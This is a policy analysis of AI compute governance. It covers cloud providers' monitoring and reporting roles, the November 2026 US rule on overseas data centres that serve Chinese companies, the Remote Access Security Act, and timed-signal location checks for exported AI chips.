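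As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models from theft and attack. It can do some of this without reading any files. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. If about that much data suddenly leaves the cluster for an unfamiliar address, the provider can warn the customer even if the data is encrypted, although the transfer might be a routine backup.

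Record keeping is the easiest role for providers, because they already keep usage records for billing. Investigators could use these records to trace the people behind a harmful model, and a regulator could compare them with a developer's report. The records link the work to an account, so their usefulness depends on how well the identity of the person who opened it was checked.

A verifier has to work out what the chips are being used for. Training usually keeps a large group of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's workload rises and falls with the number of users. Ansari reports that software trained to recognise these patterns identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power consumption, network traffic, and chip and memory use.

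That accuracy would be too low for checking every job in a large cloud. If the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary jobs, the provider would have 500 false alarms to investigate. It could avoid most of them by checking only customers with thousands of chips. A bigger uncertainty is whether the software would catch customers who try to hide their training, who might vary the workload to make it look like something else. Ansari found no systematic test of the software against such disguises.

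A cloud provider cannot tell from monitoring its machines what data a developer used or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. It would need access to the developer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, will eventually let developers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but they say this needs further research.

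As an enforcer, a cloud provider could refuse to rent chips to an unlicensed developer or shut down a system that was spreading like a computer worm. It would need to know only which account and machines to cut off, but deciding whether to cut them off is harder. A mistake could interrupt a legitimate service, and a provider that cuts off a large customer loses a lot of revenue, so someone would have to supervise the providers.

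The 2024 proposal relied mainly on record keeping and identity checks, and required training reports only for foreign customers. Heim and colleagues would extend the record keeping to American customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent dangerous models, because American developers can make them too. It would do less to keep computing power from China, unless the American customer was a front for a Chinese one.

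### What one provider would see

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed on 16-bit numbers. The work takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

69.4 million ÷ 20,000 chips ≈ 3,470 hours, or 145 days

A provider could hardly overlook a customer like this, whose bill would be about $139 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each chip.

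The provider would know the exact number of chip-hours but would have to estimate the number of operations. At their full 16-bit speed, the same chips could reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. No large training run keeps its chips at full speed, but a provider could ask questions or check how hard the chips were working after 58 days. It would also need to allow for the type of chip. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's processing performance, so 20,000 B200s could reach 10^26 operations in about 64 days at the same share of their rated speed.

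A rule based on cluster size could miss this run. Ansari notes that Order 14110 set a reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. A company would need about 50,000 H100s to reach that, even at their faster 8-bit speed. The developer with 20,000 chips would have less than half that capacity but could still perform 10^26 operations by running the chips for long enough.

### Splitting the run among ten providers

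The developer could also split the work among ten cloud companies, using them all at once or one after another.

| Arrangement | Chips at each provider | Time at each provider | Chip-hours at each provider | Operations at each provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 20,000 | 145 days | 69.4 million | 10^26 |
| Ten providers at once | 2,000 | 145 days | 6.9 million | 10^25 |
| Ten providers in turn | 20,000 | 14.5 days | 6.9 million | 10^25 |

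If the developer used all ten at once, each provider would see a fairly large customer with 250 servers. The sites would have to exchange model updates, which would leave traces in the network records. For example, a full set of updates for a model with 500 billion parameters takes up one terabyte at 16 bits per parameter. Sending it every ten seconds would need a connection of 800 gigabits per second, but sending it once an hour would need only 2.2. The developer could reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer, though training would be somewhat less efficient. A provider might notice regular transfers of similar size to the same addresses, but it couldn't read them if they were encrypted.

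If the developer used the providers in turn, copying the unfinished model to the next one every two weeks, the sites wouldn't need to communicate during training. But each provider would see a customer rent 20,000 chips and leave two weeks later, which is more conspicuous than renting 2,000. It would also be hard to find ten providers with 20,000 chips free at the right time.

In either case, each provider would record only a tenth of the threshold. Unless a provider knew about the rest of the work, it would have no reason to file a report. A regulator would have to add up the figures from all ten, but the 2024 proposal did not require providers to report the smaller amounts needed to do this.

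Ansari describes a suggestion by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that could help detect training runs split between providers. Providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold. With a warning at 10 per cent, all ten providers would send one, and an official could combine them. But a developer who used 20 providers would stay below the warning level at each. A developer could also use ten front companies with different apparent owners to hide the link between the warnings. Lowering the warning level would make splitting harder but would flag more companies that had done nothing unusual.

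### Privacy and commercial secrets

Bernabei and colleagues ask who would check on AI developers, how they would keep the information safe, and whether the checks would violate personal privacy or companies' proprietary interests. They recommend collecting as little as possible, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and not collecting the training data. They mainly discuss monitoring through chips, but the same limit would suit cloud providers.

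Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold much of the necessary information and can use it without reading customers' data. This is a good answer to the fear that providers would spy on their customers, but it is less reassuring about what happens once a government has the records. The 2024 proposal would have given the American government the size and expected finish date of a foreign developer's training run, which could reveal plans for a model the developer had not announced.

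France's AI Commission complained that Order 14110 helped reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development abroad, according to Bernabei and colleagues. Some cloud providers also compete with their customers. Google, for instance, rents out chips and trains its own models, so customers might want a guarantee that the staff who monitored their training runs could not pass the details to its researchers.

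Most of the proposal's intrusion on privacy came from its anti-hacking half, which required personal details from everyone who opened an account. A scheme limited to customers with thousands of chips would affect far fewer people, nearly all of them acting for companies.

### Small providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its rule would cost the industry between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide because the bureau did not know how many companies resold cloud services. It counted 25 main providers for the low estimate and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for the high one, although it thought most would not be affected. About 99 per cent of those resellers had fewer than 500 employees.

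The high estimate works out at roughly $93,000 a year for each company, which would be a serious expense for a small reseller. The bureau offered to let American resellers adopt a larger provider's identification programme, and to exempt companies that had good security measures against abuse. It refused to exempt all small companies, because hackers could then use the small ones.

The bureau may have underestimated the cost to large providers. It assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 relevant accounts a year and spend 20 minutes checking each one, at a cost of $39 per account. A provider with 100,000 new foreign accounts would spend $3.9 million at that rate. A large cloud company could afford this and could automate much of the work.

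Cost is a weak objection to requiring only training reports. The customers Heim and colleagues have in mind spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, and a company that can supply that much can afford to identify them. Small providers would matter mainly if developers split their work among many of them.

### Customers who go abroad

Commenters warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that the threat of restrictions would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. The proposal made such a move easier by excluding the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. A Chinese developer could also have avoided a report by renting from an independent company in Malaysia or Singapore, as long as that company was not reselling an American provider's service.

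Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on other countries adopting similar rules. In early 2024 a customer outside China would have struggled to find 20,000 advanced chips without using one of the large American companies, which gave the US government some time to negotiate. Finding them elsewhere became less difficult as data centres multiplied in South-East Asia. The United States can also regulate foreign providers through the American chips they use. It has done this with its November 2026 rule, and the proposed Remote Access Security Act would do so by extending export law to remote use.

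### Developers with their own data centres

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that companies that run their own data centres or partner closely with the largest cloud providers do much of the most advanced AI work. They would treat a company's data-centre business as a cloud provider even if its only customer is the company's own AI laboratory.

This would stop companies from avoiding the rules by calling their computing internal, but the regulator would lose the independent evidence it has when a developer rents chips, because the provider's bills can expose a false report. At a developer that uses its own chips, the same managers may control both the report and the records behind it. An outside auditor could compare the records with chip purchases and electricity use, much as BIS might do at an approved data centre abroad, but neither would show exactly what the chips had been calculating.

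### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed threshold can become too low as developers use more computing power, or too high as they learn to do more with the same amount. More ordinary models will pass 10^26 operations because companies can afford more chips. Ansari cites a recommendation that the European Union, for a similar reason, raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and review it regularly.

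Better training methods have the opposite effect. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2024 would take about 5 × 10^24 by December 2026. The 20,000 chips in the example could train it in a week, and no provider would have to report it under the original threshold. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model or train a smaller one on its answers, and Ansari warns that either method could get around a threshold.

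The bureau planned to update the technical conditions separately, which would have let it respond faster than if the threshold were written into the rule. But it would still have had to choose between missing some capable models and collecting reports on many harmless ones. A compute threshold works best for choosing which training runs to examine more closely, with tests of the finished model used to judge whether it is dangerous.

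### California's bill and the rules of 2026

California's legislature passed a bill with similar duties, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model it covered, assess whether those customers intended to train one, and be able to shut down their computing. Unlike the federal proposal, it would also have covered American customers. A narrower California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained using more than 10^26 operations, but has no equivalent duties for cloud providers.

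The European Union's AI Act also places its duties on developers. In April 2026 Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. American cloud regulation has since moved towards restricting who can use the chips, as the November 2026 rule does for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

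## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia could legally rent them in someone else's. American export law controlled where a chip went and who received it, but did not count using a chip over a network as an export. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap by adding section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The section requires a licence for chips that will go into a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

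### Why renting was legal

The gap predates the chip controls. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. BIS treated software similarly. A company could let people abroad use a program on its American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

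This made sense for ordinary software, because someone who uses a program remotely has no copy to keep or pass on. It suits AI training less well, because the customer wants a trained model, which they can download and keep after the rental ends.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that BIS could have attached limits on remote use to its export licences but had not historically done so. Such limits would have missed much of the market anyway, because in practice most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand didn't need a licence.

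### How much did Chinese companies rent?

The best evidence comes from individual deals. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. The following month China's Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Tan reports both deals and adds that Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train their latest language models. Many Chinese customers in the region have reserved computing power for five to seven years.

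Tencent's 15,000 B200s have about the same processing performance as 34,000 H100s, or two-fifths that of Huawei's Horinger site. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 weeks. If INF Tech's chips were also B200s, they would take about 18 months to do the same.

Tan uses INF Tech to question how serious the problem is for any single customer, since 2,300 chips could fine-tune a leading model but would be far too few to train a new one. The Tencent deal is better evidence that the gap mattered, because the contract covers enough capacity to train a large model. Its size doesn't show whether Tencent has done so.

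Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. That figure counts attempts, so some may have failed. Much less is known about Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States. Tan thinks this probably happens, but that the companies prefer data centres elsewhere because American officials can gather intelligence more easily at home.

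### What section 744.24 requires

According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, reexports or transfers AI chips, or computers containing them, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that will give a company from a listed country a significant volume of computing power. The listed countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, a group of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China.

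Suppose a server builder sells 2,000 H100s to a cloud company in Japan, where an ordinary shipment needs no licence. If the server builder knows that the Japanese company has already agreed to rent 1,000 of them to Tencent, the sale needs a licence. The server builder can't avoid this requirement by ignoring obvious signs of such a deal. But if the Japanese company has no customers yet, the server builder may have nothing to find out.

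The Japanese company would then have to watch for the problem itself. If it rents the 1,000 chips to Tencent a year later, their use changes even though they stay in the same racks. The EAR can treat such a change as an in-country transfer, so the company would need a licence before the rental began. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export, such as someone who bought the chips second-hand.

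The rule extends the 2023 headquarters test to companies that rent chips. Tencent could not avoid it by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, because the ultimate parent would still be Chinese, or by renting through a reseller, because the rule also covers indirect access. BIS expects suppliers and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. They will face the same difficulty in doing this that Nvidia had with Megaspeed.

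The EAR normally don't cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that section 744.24 has no such exemption, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by building an American-origin chip into a foreign machine.

BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, but it would presume denial if Tencent applied to buy B200s for its own data centre in Japan or Shanghai. Renting is therefore still the easiest lawful way for a Chinese company to use Nvidia's faster chips.

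### The 12 million threshold

A volume of computing power is "significant" if the chips' combined TPP exceeds 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 standard servers. A customer would reach the limit with fewer chips if they were newer.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
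| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | about 575 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 |

INF Tech's rental would be about seven times the limit if its chips were B200s, and Tencent's would be 45 times the limit. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model would also have exceeded the limit, by a factor of 2.7.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities that a network joins so that they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose the Japanese cloud company rents H100s to one Chinese customer and has no other customers from the listed countries:

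| Arrangement | TPP supplied to the customer | Licence under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 750 chips in Tokyo | 11.85 million | No |
| 400 chips in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka, at linked sites | 12.64 million in total | Yes |
| 400 chips in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka, at separate sites | 6.32 million at each site | No |

Whether sites are linked or separate may be hard to establish. Even if the cloud company runs Tokyo and Osaka separately, the customer could train one model at both by sending encrypted updates between them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might add them together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

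It is also unclear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to supplying "companies" and in another to supplying "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s at the same data centre in Tokyo, a cautious operator would count all 800 chips together and apply for a licence.

Since TPP measures speed, the threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for one day would exceed it while using only 24,000 chip-hours, but one that rented 750 for a year would stay below it while using about 6.6 million. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those 750 chips would perform nearly 10^25 operations in that year, which is about the European Union's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

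A company could get more chips by renting 750 from each of several unrelated providers. It would need 27 providers to assemble the 20,000 H100s of a large training run, and would have to coordinate the work over slow connections. The threshold therefore seriously hinders very large runs, but a patient developer could still train a medium-sized model below it.

### Rentals that began before the rule

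A data centre that was already supplying more than the threshold when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, the deadline is 17 February 2027. Applying by then isn't enough, so operators depend on how quickly BIS processes applications. The comment period ends four weeks before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to change the rule.

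An operator that misses the deadline must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". BIS has good reason to rely on that threat. If the chips arrived lawfully and the same customer keeps using them, nothing has been exported since the rule took effect, and it is hard to identify a new transfer either. BIS can, however, make it harder for the operator to buy more chips.

This would be a powerful threat to an operator that plans to expand. An operator whose customer has reserved all its chips for five to seven years might worry less, because the contract could last for most of the chips' useful life, but the operator would still need spare parts and, eventually, replacements.

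In the rule, BIS also makes several claims about the legal position of data centres that served Chinese companies in the past. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". BIS's May 2026 guidance let genuine operators keep using their chips, and an operator could reasonably have read that as permission to keep its Chinese customers too.

### Shops and social media

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception is valuable to companies such as ByteDance, which needs a great deal of computing power to choose videos for TikTok's users and also trains language models.

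The same chips can run recommendation systems and train language models. If ByteDance rented 5,000 H100s in Japan for recommendations and used half of them to train a language model, that half would be more than three times the threshold. Billing records wouldn't reveal this, and the pattern of use might not either, because training a large recommender system can also keep many chips busy at once. The operator might have to rely on ByteDance's word or ask to inspect the software.

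### Rentals inside the United States

Section 744.24 doesn't require a licence when Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company for use in Virginia, even though BIS applies the section to data centres "wherever located". A licence is required only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer abroad, and this sale involves none of these. Bringing the chips from a factory in Taiwan to Virginia is an import. Tan adds that even a sale to the American subsidiary of a foreign company isn't an export under BIS's authority, as long as the subsidiary operates in the United States.

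The rule therefore appears not to cover chips rented inside the United States. Alibaba could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence, but the cloud company would need one to supply the same service from new chips in Japan. Tan warned six months before the rule that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to consider American ones.

Such a move would do little to deny China computing power, but American cloud providers would earn the revenue and American intelligence agencies could learn more about Chinese AI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan says providers have the technical ability to monitor customers' work, though they generally say they don't do so. Chinese companies know about these powers, and some may prefer to stay below the threshold abroad.

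### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover both American and foreign data centres. The bill would change the definition of an export to include remote access to computing power, so BIS could require a licence for the rental itself. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. By May 2026, according to Tan, the House had passed a revised version with support from both parties. It still needed the Senate's approval.

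Under the bill, the 5,000 chips in Virginia could need a licence. BIS could also act against a Japanese operator that had no plans to buy more chips, because the bill would allow civil and criminal penalties against cloud companies in the United States and abroad. But BIS would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no business in the United States, and might still have to threaten to cut off the company's supply of chips.

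The bill would not ban any rentals by itself. BIS would first have to write the detailed rules, and could choose never to do so. Tan suggests the power alone might be useful in negotiations with Beijing, since Washington could threaten to use it.

BIS would also have to decide which customers to cover. If it restricted only Chinese companies, they could hide behind shell companies, disguise their internet addresses or split their work among data centres. If it restricted all foreign customers, providers wouldn't have to work out which ones were Chinese, but they would lose a lot of business and American allies would object. Section 744.24 restricts only customers from the listed countries, so providers have the harder job of identifying them.

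### Is it safer to rent out chips than to sell them?

BIS asked the public what to do about AI development through cloud providers. In their response, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) opposed a ban on renting chips because they thought it would waste a useful means of control. Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford.

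Heim and Egan argue that a government loses most of its control over a chip when the buyer receives it. The government can still punish the buyer for breaking the rules, but it can't change what the chip does. A cloud provider only rents out the chip, so it can check the customer's identity repeatedly, measure how much computing power the customer uses and cut off access at any point. A monitored rental in an American data centre would therefore be safer than a sale.

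They recommended identity checks for customers whose training runs passed 10^26 operations, and a ban on rentals of that size to companies on BIS's Entity List. They would let other Chinese companies keep renting until there was evidence of serious danger. They warned that a broader ban would take business away from American cloud companies, send customers to less regulated countries and give China another reason to develop its own chips.

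Cutting off a customer stops further training much faster than recovering a chip from Shanghai would, but it does not affect models the customer has already trained. If Tencent finished a dangerous model in 12 weeks and downloaded it, ending the rental in week 13 would achieve little. American officials would have to recognise the danger before or during training.

Heim and Egan thought they could do so because American companies led in AI and would reach each new generation of models first. Executive Order 14110 required those companies to share their safety test results with the government, so officials would know the risks before deciding what Chinese customers could rent. Officials lost that warning when President Trump revoked the order.

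The argument is also much stronger for American cloud companies than for foreign ones. An American company has to obey an American order to cut off a customer. The Japanese company that supplies Tencent is subject to Japanese law and has $1.2 billion at stake in keeping the service running. BIS can threaten its future supply of chips, but can't switch off the chips it already has. The rentals Tan describes were in foreign data centres, where American control was weakest.

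Heim and Egan also proposed ways to monitor smaller rentals, which could help close the gaps in section 744.24. American cloud companies would report twice a year how much AI computing power each region was renting. A sudden rise in small Chinese rentals could be a sign that developers were splitting up their training. Providers could also compare customer lists through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the names two lists share without revealing the others. This could expose a company that rented 750 chips from each of several providers, if it used the same name with each.

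### The case for waiting

Tan accepts that it is somewhat inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but let the same customer rent it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Tan concludes that the United States will eventually have to restrict cloud rentals if it wants to keep limiting China's access to the most advanced AI, but sees good reasons not to rush.

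Washington can surprise Beijing with cloud controls only once. If it holds them in reserve, it can use them when Chinese AI becomes more threatening. But a restriction is most useful before the customer has trained the threatening model, so waiting can make it less useful. BIS has kept some leverage by reviewing applications case by case, because it can still offer or refuse licences as relations with China change.

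China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, partly in response to American tariffs. The two sides then suspended the measures for a year. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need, so restricting them again could do great harm.

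Tan suggested that, if the government did act, BIS should examine licence applications only for clusters with enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Section 744.24 sets a much lower threshold of 760 H100s. This makes it harder for Chinese developers to split their work, but BIS will also receive applications for many rentals that could never produce a leading model. In May 2026 BIS was already struggling to enforce the controls on hardware.

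Departments within the administration disagreed about whether to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his department and others had spent months pushing for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, but that the Commerce Department had stood in the way, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the White House had forced Commerce to publish the rule.

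### What the industry stands to lose

Nvidia argues that foreign developers who can use American chips will keep building on American technology. Supporters of the restrictions reply that Chinese developers can use that computing power to catch up with American AI companies and take their customers. Both could happen, with Nvidia selling more chips while American developers lose business to Chinese competitors that use them.

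Cloud companies' more immediate complaint is the cost of checking customers and turning away some who would have paid well. Industry groups and foreign governments also object to giving the American government broad authority over services in other countries. Governments in South-East Asia could lose revenue from data centres on their territory because of an American rule.

Tan warns that foreign data centres might respond by buying Chinese chips. American suppliers could lose a lot of business, because South-East Asia's market for renting out space, power and cooling for servers may grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. But Chinese suppliers had too few chips to export many in 2026, so a data centre in Malaysia that gave up Nvidia's chips to keep its Chinese customers would struggle to find enough replacements. That could change by the time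 operators now signing five-to-seven-year contracts choose their next chips, if Chinese production grows as quickly as Epoch AI expects.

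## Location checks on chips and the Chip Security Act

Officials mostly learn where exported chips are from shipping papers, audits and visits. In the Megaspeed case, these methods failed to account for tens of thousands of chips. A chip can also give evidence of its location by answering timed signals from servers at known places, because a fast answer can't have come from far away. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require some way of checking that exported AI chips have not gone to China. The department could choose timed signals, but the version a House committee approved in March also allowed audits or signed statements.

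### How a chip proves its identity

The timing of a reply is useful only if the server knows which chip sent it. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can prove their identity through attestation. During production, the manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate with a matching public key. The chip signs messages with its secret key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody can produce one without the secret key.

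The chip can also sign a record of the firmware, or built-in software, it is running. Whoever checks the attestation compares this record with the manufacturer's reference values and confirms that the certificate is still valid. Intel, which offers a service for checking Nvidia's chips, says a customer can run the comparison locally but still needs Nvidia's online service for the reference values and the certificate's status. An enforcement scheme based on attestation would therefore need Nvidia's help, even if someone else ran the servers.

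Serial-number stickers allegedly made the dummy servers in the Super Micro case look real. A dummy has no cryptographic key, so it could not have answered a request for attestation.

### Turning time into distance

Brass and Aarne set out the method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A check has four steps:

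1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key. The number is new each time, so nobody can record an old reply and play it back.
3. The machine that holds the chip sends the signed reply to the landmark. Most AI chips can't run an internet connection themselves, so an ordinary processor passes the messages on without ever holding the key.
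4. The landmark checks the signature and calculates how far away the chip could be.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. It can be at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore, and the Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,970 km away, so the chip is in neither. The 10 milliseconds include the time the chip took to sign the number, but the landmark doesn't need to subtract it because including it only makes the chip look farther away than it is.

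The closer a country is to China, the faster the reply has to be:

| Landmark | Approximate distance to the nearest part of mainland China or Hainan | Slowest reply that rules out both |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,970 km | 13 milliseconds |
| Tokyo | 1,100 km | 7 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 5.5 milliseconds |
| Seoul | 350 km | 2.3 milliseconds |

A chip that is where its owner says it is should pass the location check easily in Singapore, but in South Korea it might fail if its connection were slow or the nearest landmark were in another city.

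Signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 km per millisecond, so a calculation using this speed would put the chip in the Singapore example within 1,000 km of the landmark. This tighter estimate is only safe if the chip's owner has no faster connection, such as a radio link. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo, about 400 km from Osaka, whose signals take 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka one way. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, so it can't be in China. At the full speed of light, the limit is 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo would let the check rule out China for this chip. IAPS's rough experiments suggested that calculations using the full speed of light might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are.

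A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If the same chip were in Shanghai, its signals would take 24.24 milliseconds to reach Osaka. At fibre speed, that delay would only place the chip within 4,848 km of Osaka, a range that includes both Shanghai and Tokyo. Internet traffic also often takes roundabout routes. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. An owner can also delay replies on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls the round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because it can show that a chip is near a permitted place, but not that it is in a forbidden one. A workable rule would require each chip to reply quickly enough from time to time, and require an investigation if it didn't.

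Officials can narrow down the area by using several landmarks, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. An unsigned memo, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS paper. The landmarks would first time signals to one another to measure how delay relates to distance in each region. They would then signal each chip about 20 times and keep only the fastest result, because congestion can only slow a reply. Officials would act only if suspicious readings continued for hours or days.

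Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals rarely get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Timed signals also reveal less about the owner, since they give only a rough location and nothing about what the chip is calculating. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip with better protected hardware could do the timing itself and report only that it was in a permitted area.

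### What researchers have tested

Developers have built a basic working location check for Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so the prototype is good evidence that the method doesn't need a new chip. It is much weaker evidence of how the method would work across thousands of data centres, including some whose owners want to cheat.

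Accuracy depends on how close the landmarks are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports locating a rented B200 to within 79 km in an area with many landmarks, and an older V100 to within 298 km where the nearest landmark was farther away. Earlier academic tests on ordinary computers were accurate to about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and to a similar distance in the United States with 450. An error of 100 km hardly matters in Singapore, but it could matter a great deal in northern Vietnam because the region borders China.

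IAPS estimated in 2024 that a system with a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It allowed $1,500 to $3,000 to install each landmark server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it, so 40 servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer cites, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each. Avellar and Grunewald add as much as $1 million for the firmware. Even $12.5 million is about 5 per cent of BIS's budget for 2026. None of these figures includes the cost of investigating chips that fail the check, which could easily be larger.

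### Chips that don't answer

A chip can reply to a timed signal only when it is switched on and connected to a network. The servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China in the spring of 2025 left within about three weeks, quite possibly before anyone had plugged them in, so timed signals would not have stopped them. But by the time Super Micro's auditors arrived that August, about 15,000 chips would still not have replied to a landmark. Company-1 could still have claimed that the servers were in storage, unless its purchase terms had set a deadline for the first reply.

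A smuggler in Shanghai has no reason to let a chip respond to a location check, since a slow reply would only draw attention to it. Most smuggled chips would therefore not respond. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, sets out the critics' objection that lawfully held chips often don't respond either. Large cloud companies don't run all their chips at once, and some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons.

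Checking over a longer period helps to distinguish chips that are switched off from chips that have been smuggled. If 5 per cent of the chips at a 35,000-chip site were switched off on a given day, 1,750 would fail to respond, the same number as if 5 per cent had been sold to China. Over a few months, most of the chips that were only switched off would come back online, and an inspector could visit the site and ask to see the rest. Data centres that are permanently cut off from the internet would need inspections anyway.

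### Who is using the chip?

A location check can't show who rents a chip or what they do with it. INF Tech uses its 2,300 Blackwell chips from Shanghai, but they would pass every location check because they are in Indonesia. Location checks would therefore not help enforce the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. They also would not reveal a change of owner if the chip stayed in the same city.

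Officials would also need a register of where each chip is supposed to be. They could then notice that a chip sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur was responding from Jakarta. If they knew only that a chip was outside China, a smuggler could move it around South-East Asia until it was convenient to send it to China.

### Stolen keys and false timings

The location check depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a decoy in Singapore, which would answer promptly while the real chip worked in China. The landmark would measure the distance to the decoy, and the chip would wrongly appear to be in Singapore.

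AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a security specialist who says Nvidia stores the key on the processor die, where only highly specialised tools could reach it. However, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. Every chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each one, which would be slow and expensive for a shipment of thousands. A software flaw that exposed the keys without laboratory work would be much more serious.

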